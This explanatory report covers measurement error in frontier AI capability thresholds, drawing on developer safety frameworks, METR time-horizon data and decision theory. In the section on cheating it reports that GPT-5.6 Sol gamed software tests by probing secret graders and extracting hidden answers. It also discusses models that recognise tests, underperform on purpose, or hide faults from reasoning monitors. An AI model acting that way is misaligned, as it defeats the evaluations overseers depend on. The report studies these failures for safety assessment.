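# Measurement error in AI capability thresholds, and the incentives to avoid testing or to misreport

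## What a capability threshold is and what follows from crossing it

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which the developer has promised, or a law requires, stronger safeguards or some other action. Thresholds are the core of frontier AI safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies explain how they test their most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. Anthropic issued its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, covers twelve companies.

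A threshold has no effect until someone tests whether a model has crossed it. The tests are imprecise, and the company that runs them usually also bears the burden if the model has crossed. The subject therefore combines the statistical problem of acting on noisy results with the economic problem of getting honest results from a company that would prefer low scores.

### From threat scenario to safeguard

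The reasoning behind a threshold starts with a threat scenario. In one that recurs across the frameworks, a novice wants to make and release a biological weapon. This person might have a bachelor's degree in a science but no experience with dangerous pathogens. The frameworks assume that the novice is held back by a lack of know-how, which a model could supply by explaining procedures and working out why an experiment failed. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the worry as lower barriers to known threats and possibly to new ones.

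The developer then works out which capabilities a model would need for the scenario to come true. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets each level at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need. For the novice scenario, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

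The threshold is only a written description, so to apply it the developer needs an evaluation, meaning any test or study that estimates whether a model has the capability. For the novice scenario, this might be a set of questions about laboratory faults, a session in which biologists try to get dangerous help from the model, or a trial that compares novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. Evaluators call the difference between the two groups uplift. The result of an evaluation depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompting, tools or further training, to bring out the most a model can do.

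The developer uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the novice threshold, which it labels CB-1. It also found, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon.

For models with CB-1 capability, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers, which are automatic filters that screen requests and answers. It also promises exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Customers see these safeguards in the differences between two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting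 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable is open to everyone but blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to another model, Opus 5, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

Crossing a threshold can also require a developer to halt work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists pausing or restricting development among the uses of thresholds, along with further assessment and added safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic pledged in its first policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

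A developer may also strengthen protections without finding that a model has crossed the relevant threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections although it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. With Claude Mythos 5, it added protections against novel weapons as well as known ones, although it found that the model had crossed only CB-1.

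### The wording, the score and the ability itself

People discussing thresholds often confuse the wording of a threshold, the test score used as a proxy for it, and what the model can actually do. Suppose, for example, that a developer adopts Anthropic's wording for the novice threshold. It gives its model 100 questions about laboratory faults and treats 70 correct answers as the sign that the model could significantly help a novice. The model answers 62 correctly, and the developer announces that the model is below the threshold.

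The developer knows that the model scored below 70 on this test, but the test only estimates whether a patient novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Nobody can check that directly, because it would mean letting novices try. The threshold's wording is also open to interpretation, so two biologists can agree on the score of 62 and still disagree about how much help is "significant".

Measurement error is the difference between a model's true capability and the capability an evaluation measures. Part of it is random noise, which varies between runs of the same test. The rest is systematic bias, which repeating the test does not remove. Weak elicitation, for example, lowers the score on every run.

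Real findings often lack a numerical cutoff like the 70 in the invented example. In one test of Mythos 5.2, expert teams used the model on a project involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and 13 of 16 participants thought the task could not be done in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic never stated what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

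Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on an argument from many kinds of evidence. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, the earlier CB-2 finding rested mostly on exercises in which the model failed to give good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. People have to recognise these shortcomings and decide how much they matter. This approach is more flexible than a fixed test, which can become outdated within months, but it leaves outsiders without a score they can check against the threshold.

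### False clears and false alarms

A false clear is a finding that a model is below the threshold when it is actually above it, and a false alarm is the reverse.

In the novice scenario, a false clear means the developer sells the model without the filters it needs. An attack would harm people who had no dealings with the developer and no say in the test. The developer may also face lawsuits or lose trust, but only if an attack happens and somebody traces it to the model. Until then, the developer earns revenue from a product that was cheaper to release.

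A false alarm harms the developer and its legitimate users, especially biologists. The developer builds and runs unnecessary safeguards, may delay a release, and turns away customers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce wrongful refusals, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Those refusals were filter errors on a model that Anthropic believed was over the novice threshold, so they aren't evidence of a false alarm about the model, but they show how a false alarm would hinder researchers without any benefit.

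The commercial cost of a delay is harder to estimate. In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, though no threshold required it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company's shares nonetheless rose 15.9% that day, so investors do not always punish caution. Even so, a developer generally bears much of the cost of a false alarm but only a fraction of the harm from a false clear, and it usually decides how to interpret a doubtful result.

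### Who tests, who decides and who reports

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but need approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires outside review if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model over the threshold for automating AI research and its public version has significant redactions.

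Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's companion *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers input from external experts and the allocation of responsibility. The *Preparedness Framework*'s "High" biological threshold, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat, which is similar to Anthropic's CB-1. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines keep a threshold from drifting upward as capable models spread, but when two companies use different baselines, their findings are not directly comparable.

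Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is from April 2026. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*), an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company deploys a model broadly. In its review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter Frontier Risk welcomes the update overall but calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the company's continued reliance on internal judgment.

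Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* derives its thresholds from catastrophic outcomes. In that framework's predecessor, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk. xAI, the developer of Grok, announced quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). Under the June 2026 version, xAI itself judges whether emerging risks are significant and severe enough to warrant new controls. METR's comparison, which covers older versions, does not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development or among those with provisions on elicitation.

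| Company and version | Biological threshold or nearest equivalent | Who assesses and decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training. CB-2: a substitute for rare experts in developing novel weapons | In-house experts assess; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High: meaningful help that lets novices create known threats | Safety Advisory Group advises; leadership decides |
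| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Critical Capability Level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Internal governance body approves a safety case |
| Meta, version 2 | Catastrophic chemical or biological outcomes | Meta, through its own review process |
| xAI, June 2026 | Malicious use, a broader category that takes in weapons | xAI |

Each company also writes the public account of its own results, usually in a system card, which is released with a new model and describes how the model was tested. Meta has added Safety & Preparedness Reports.

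Outsiders contribute evidence and criticism, but under the companies' frameworks the developer still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and a group called Frontier Design. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment partly because of its work with external testers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access like that of employees.

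### Why capability, and not risk or computing power

A threshold could instead be set on risk itself, which is what the public cares about. For instance, it could be a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills more than a given number of people. To calculate that chance, a developer would need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would fail for reasons unconnected with AI, and how well the safeguards would work. Such attacks are rare, so there is little data for estimating any of these figures. To apply a capability threshold, the developer needs only an estimate of what the model can do.

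Capability thresholds leave out other factors that affect risk. A model slightly above the novice threshold but behind good filters may be less dangerous than one slightly below it that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic partly makes up for this in its Risk Reports, which assess the risk that remains after safeguards. It also labels its list "capability or usage" thresholds, because the danger of sabotage by an AI system depends on how heavily an organisation relies on it.

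A developer can count the computing power used in training, measured in arithmetic operations, before testing anything, and an outsider can check the count against hardware and electricity use. This makes it useful for deciding which companies a rule should cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. But computing power is a poor guide to ability, because developers keep learning to get more from the same amount. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective increase is ninefold, but a threshold based on computing power would capture only the tripling of computing power. A count of operations also can't distinguish a model trained on virology from one whose developer removed virology from its training data.

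Capability is more closely related to harm than compute is, and easier to estimate than risk. A capability threshold also depends more than a compute or risk threshold does on a test that someone has to design, run and interpret.

Results close to a threshold are already common. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described its finding on CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical cyber capability, the level above High.

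The narrowest case is a threshold that Anthropic sets partly at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to the automation of research. In August 2026 the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR got 1.97 from the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had determined, based on what it expected from future models, that the threshold was met.

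Anthropic's declaration was inconvenient for the company, so a developer's stake in a result does not always determine it. But Anthropic chose the threshold, held the data, could redact what METR published and made the final decision. What should happen when a measurement is uncertain and the company making it has a stake in the result?

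## Why a test score can differ from what a model can do

A simple equation separates the main sources of measurement error in an evaluation's result, or reading:

reading = true capability − elicitation shortfall + noise

True capability is the most the model can do at the task the threshold describes. The elicitation shortfall is the part of that ability the testers failed to bring out, so it can be zero but never negative. Noise is chance variation in the score, from things like which questions the testers picked and how the model happened to answer them. It raises the score about as often as it lowers it.

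In the earlier example, a developer's model answers 62 of 100 questions about laboratory faults correctly, and the cutoff is 70. If the questions are a random sample of all those the developer might have asked, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 to 72, so the model's true score could be above the cutoff and the result could be bad luck. If the model also got 62% right on a test of 400 questions, the interval would narrow to between about 57 and 67, and bad luck would no longer be a good explanation.

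But if a better prompt would have raised the score by ten points, the model's true score is 72, which is over the cutoff. Asking 400 questions with the poor prompt only makes the developer more confident in 62, and so more confident in the wrong conclusion that the model is under the cutoff. This error can only lower the score, so it doesn't cancel out over many evaluations as noise does.

The equation also assumes that the test measures the ability the threshold describes. If it measures something else, this adds another bias, which can make the score too high or too low. The test must also include problems the model cannot solve. Otherwise the score stops rising while the model's capability keeps growing.

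### Few tasks and few runs

METR's time horizon is the best-documented example of noise in AI evaluation. It measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the model can complete. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. The measure is relevant to capability thresholds because METR uses it to help judge whether a model could automate AI research.

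METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

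METR calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and runs, refitting the curve each time, and measuring how much h varies. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts, but not for weak elicitation or the possibility that the whole set of tasks is a poor guide to the ability in question.

Repeating the same tasks removes only part of the noise. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied only on the remaining tasks, so extra runs would add information only about those. METR would need new tasks to learn more about GPT-5's general ability.

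In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Some central estimates also changed considerably. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models had not changed, and METR attributed the differences mainly to the new set of tasks and random noise.

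A few tasks can also have a large effect on a single model's score. In a review of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when publicly available tasks were left out. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems of a kind that Opus 4.6 is especially good at, and METR suspects that it mostly illustrates how much a handful of tasks can matter. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic denied training on these tasks.

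The choice of curve also affects the score. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and those failures made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed the 50% line at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better.

METR's measurements also depend on how long tasks take people, but it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. The largest of a set of noisy figures are usually too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures, which would make the strongest models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's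 horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

Another correction works in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, so a task that most people failed can look easier than it was. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Random uncertainty about human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

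The estimated speed of improvement was much more stable, with the doubling time of the horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. This is reassuring for forecasters but less so for anyone applying a capability threshold, which depends on the level a model has reached rather than how fast models are improving.

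### Weak elicitation

Evaluators usually run a language model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action. METR first tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the main test and checks afterward whether the limit on how much text the model could use was high enough. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

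Testers try to reduce the shortfall between a model's score and what it can do, but they can't directly observe how much remains because they know only the best performance they obtained. For instance, a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. After release, users may find better methods than the testers did, so a score that was reasonable on the day of release can become too low even if the model hasn't changed. A developer could also hold back effort on purpose, but a shortfall can arise in good faith when a deadline limits testing.

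When METR switched to a new software system for running evaluations, it tested five models on the same tasks with both the old system and the new one. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. The other three showed no statistically significant difference, and on the enlarged set of tasks the gaps nearly vanished. This suggests that two competent setups often give similar results, but it doesn't show how close either came to the most the models could do.

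Giving a model more resources can raise its score more than moving to the next model does. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 working alone, 0.8 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In a mode that shares the work among several subagents, Sol scored 91.9, a further gain of 3.1 points (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). If a developer had set a threshold at 90 on this test, Sol would have exceeded it only in the subagent mode.

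These comparisons come from coding tests. They don't support a general correction, such as adding 10% to every score, because the shortfall varies with the model, the task and the testers' skill.

Outside evaluators may have to rely partly on the developer's word about how well a test elicits a model's abilities. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used its own results, records of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities and how to elicit them. Relying on OpenAI was sensible because it knew the model best, but if its staff had missed a better way of using the model, METR could have missed it too.

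### Tests that are too easy

Evaluators need tasks that a model fails in order to find the point at which it succeeds half the time. As models improve, evaluators run out of such tasks. Researchers call a test saturated when the strongest models get almost everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them.

METR ran into this problem in spring 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. None was longer than 30 hours, so METR got the upper part of the interval by extending the curve beyond its longest task. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

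If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, the result for Mythos Preview would have been consistent with the model being either well below it or well above it. More runs of the same 228 tasks would hardly have helped, because too few of them were difficult.

Saturation affects other kinds of test too. *Think Fast* studies what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on that study's tasks, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could give only a rough range for the model's time horizon, from 8 minutes to an hour.

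A saturated test can still correctly flag a model. If a model scores 99 out of 100 on an easy test with a cutoff of 70, the developer must act. But a high score is inconclusive when the true threshold lies beyond the test's hardest question. A low score on the easy test used to be good evidence that a model was safe, since a model that fails easy problems will probably fail hard ones. A high score removes that evidence without showing that the model can solve the hard problems. In biology, evaluators say such results fall in a "zone of ambiguity".

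Harder tests are expensive. If specialists made two 32-hour attempts at each of 50 new tasks, the work would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time the tasks were ready, models might have improved enough to score near the maximum on them too.

METR introduced harder tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. METR can now measure time horizons that were too long for its older tasks to measure reliably. But on the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, so human performance is becoming less useful for comparison.

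METR also added more open-ended tasks, where models do worse. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Because models still have room to improve on these tasks, the results are better at separating strong models from stronger ones. However, a program can't mark an evaluation design right or wrong, so people have to grade it, which takes longer than automatic scoring and makes their judgment a new source of error.

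### Models that cheat, or recognise the test

METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol describes a different obstacle, which is cheating. In June 2026, METR ran the model on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

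METR then had to decide how to count these attempts, and its estimate depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

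The standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure. That is right if the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it understates the ability of a model that could have and merely took a shortcut. Counting the attempt as a success overstates the ability of a model that could only pass by cheating. When METR left these attempts out, it had no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time human work.

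METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The conclusion may well be correct, but it came from background knowledge about AI progress, and METR's own test contributed little.

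More runs would not have solved this problem, because the model would have kept cheating, but repairing the test might solve it. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts also affect how often a model cheats.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A model that does worse on purpose lowers its score just as weak elicitation does, and this can recur on every run. METR looked for this in GPT-5 by having another AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

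Such a review works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR noticed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But it warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them. If so, a clean result would be weaker evidence than it appears.

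### Tests of the wrong thing

A test can have plenty of hard questions, excellent elicitation and an honest model, and still measure the wrong ability, which specialists call a problem of validity. For example, a model might answer the questions about laboratory faults perfectly because they resemble textbook exercises, yet be of little use to a novice who can't describe what has gone wrong. Its score would cause a false alarm. Another model might do badly on the questions but be able to guide the novice through the work, so its score would give a false clear.

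Evidence from ordinary work suggests that tests of general ability often overstate what models can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Those two are roughly level on the index but were 17 points apart on the real tasks, which were graded by hand.

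One reason is that test designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work and that models do worse on messier ones. The people it times also know less about a task's background than an employee would, so they take longer. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. The commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice and that the gap is growing.

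If that is correct, a threshold for automating AI research that relied on such tests would tend to produce false alarms. This is an exception to the idea that evaluations underestimate what models can do. It applies less well to misuse, because someone planning an attack doesn't need a model that performs like a reliable employee. If a model gives usable help one time in five, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is nearly 90%. The person must also recognise the good answer, which a novice may not be able to do.

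Time horizons can also mislead because equal steps on the scale don't always require equal improvements in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that treated them as equal progress would misjudge how close a model was to a threshold.

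### How a crossing can go unnoticed

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, used a mathematical model to study what imperfect tests mean for a threshold. In their model, danger is measured on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and each test looks for danger at a particular level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which a test finds danger. Tests for levels that the AI system hasn't reached always come out negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

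How far it lags depends on test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger at a given level. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

P(miss) = e^(−k(y − y*))

When a system has only just crossed the threshold, few tests lie between the threshold and its true level, and all of them may miss the crossing. As the system becomes more capable, more tests apply and they are less likely to all miss it. The developer therefore tends to learn of the crossing after it happens. On average, the estimate eventually trails the true level by about 1/k levels, where k is the sensitivity of the tests, so a sensitivity of 0.5 means a lag of about two levels.

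In one example from Bova and colleagues, the threshold is at level 5. If the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout, the chance that they have not detected the crossing by the time the system reaches level 10 is e^(−2.5), or about 0.08. Now suppose that sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. The system then passes through one level at a sensitivity of 0.5 and four at 0.1, so the exponent shrinks to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the chance of missing the crossing rises to e^(−0.9), or about 0.4.

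Better tests just above the threshold greatly reduce the chance of a miss. If the sensitivity between levels 5 and 6 is 2 instead of 0.5, that chance falls to about 0.1, even though testing is just as poor from level 6 upward. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, the chance rises above 0.8. Adding any number of tests below the threshold would not change these figures.

The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real evaluation. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are strong and unlikely to hold in practice. Dangerous abilities may not fit on one scale, and nobody has measured the sensitivity of actual tests in the way the model requires. The model also excludes false alarms from the start, so it isn't evidence that false clears are more common. It also treats the chances of detection at different levels as independent, but a single weak prompt could make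 every test fail together, which would make the real chance of a miss higher than the formula gives.

The calculation shows why it is risky to infer safety from a long record of negative results if most of the tests were for lesser dangers. But Bova and colleagues also advise against testing only at the threshold. A developer that did so would not see a model approaching the threshold, and might have no safeguards ready when the model crossed it.

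## How far below the threshold to act when the two errors cost different amounts

When a result is uncertain, a developer has to choose which error to risk, based on how likely each one is and how much loss it would cause. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given everything the developer knows. Let A be the loss from a false alarm and C the loss from a false clear.

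Suppose the developer acts, meaning that it applies the safeguards the threshold calls for. It is then wrong only if the model is below the threshold, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. If it does not act, it is wrong only if the model is above the threshold, and its expected cost is p × C. Acting is cheaper when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to

p > A / (A + C)

A developer that waits until the probability of a crossing exceeds 50% is treating the two errors as equally bad. If a false clear is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when that probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

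This is a standard result in statistical decision theory. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives it for factories approving a production process. High capability is desirable there, so the direction is reversed, and the factory should approve a process only if the chance that it falls short of the requirement is small enough.

The rule works even without a test score. If a panel of biologists thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and a false clear is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should still act. Developers have sometimes acted on such doubts, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

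### Guard bands

Where a test does give a score, the developer can turn the rule into a safety margin, as inspectors of manufactured goods have done for decades. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106:2012), an international guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), separates the tolerance limit, which applies to an item's true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. For example, a regulation might allow waste water to contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre, while a cautious inspector accepts only samples that measure 8 or less. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band.

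Metrologists name the two errors after the people each one usually harms. Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad item, and producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. For AI thresholds, consumer's risk is the chance of a false clear and producer's risk is the chance of a false alarm, although a false clear can also harm people who have never used the model.

With no guard band, a reading very close to the limit has about a 50% chance of leading to the wrong decision. A guard band makes one kind of error less likely but the other more likely. In one of OIML's examples, a machine makes resistors, 90% of which meet the specification. The manufacturer measures each one and uses narrow guard bands. Out of 100 resistors, it accepts 84, only one of which is bad. This reduces the share of bad resistors among those it ships from 10% to about 1%, but 7 of the 16 it rejects are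 good.

The guard band can also be on the other side of the limit. If a police radar has an uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above. This makes sense if wrongly accusing a driver is the worse error. A developer that waits for a score well above the threshold before acting uses the same kind of margin, which protects the developer but exposes the public to more risk.

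The international manufacturing standard ISO 14253-1 sets a default guard band of two standard deviations, which limits the chance of accepting a bad item to 2.3%. The cost rule gives the same limit if a wrong acceptance costs about 43 times as much as a wrong rejection. OIML calls the choice of limits a business or policy decision and does not recommend a cost ratio.

### A margin of eight points

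Suppose a threshold is at 50 points on some test. The noise in a model's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and the testers know nothing else about the model. If a false clear costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, they should act once there is a 5% chance that the true score is above 50. On a bell curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the developer should act from a score of

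50 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 41.8

The safety margin is therefore 8.2 points. Other cost ratios give other margins, and the last column of the table shows how often each margin would falsely flag a model whose true score is 45.

| Cost of a false clear relative to a false alarm | Act if the chance of a crossing exceeds | Act from a score of | Chance of flagging a model truly at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50 | 16% |
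| 4 times | 20% | 45.8 | 44% |
| 9 times | 10% | 43.6 | 61% |
| 19 times | 5% | 41.8 | 74% |
| 99 times | 1% | 38.4 | 91% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 34.5 | 98% |

With the 8.2-point margin, the developer would clear only 5% of models exactly at the threshold, but it would also flag about 74% of models whose true score is 45. Those false flags are worth accepting if clearing a model that has reached the threshold is 19 times as bad as flagging one that hasn't.

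A more precise test would cause fewer false alarms. Four times as many questions would cut the standard deviation to about 2.5, so the developer could wait to act until a model scored 45.9 and still clear only 5% of models at the threshold. It would then flag a model whose true score is 45 only about 36% of the time.

Without a margin, adding test questions doesn't make the decision more reliable for a model exactly at the threshold. Jiang and Yang's *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that an item exactly at the threshold passes about half the time, however large the sample. A larger sample only narrows the range of true values for which the chance of passing is close to 50%.

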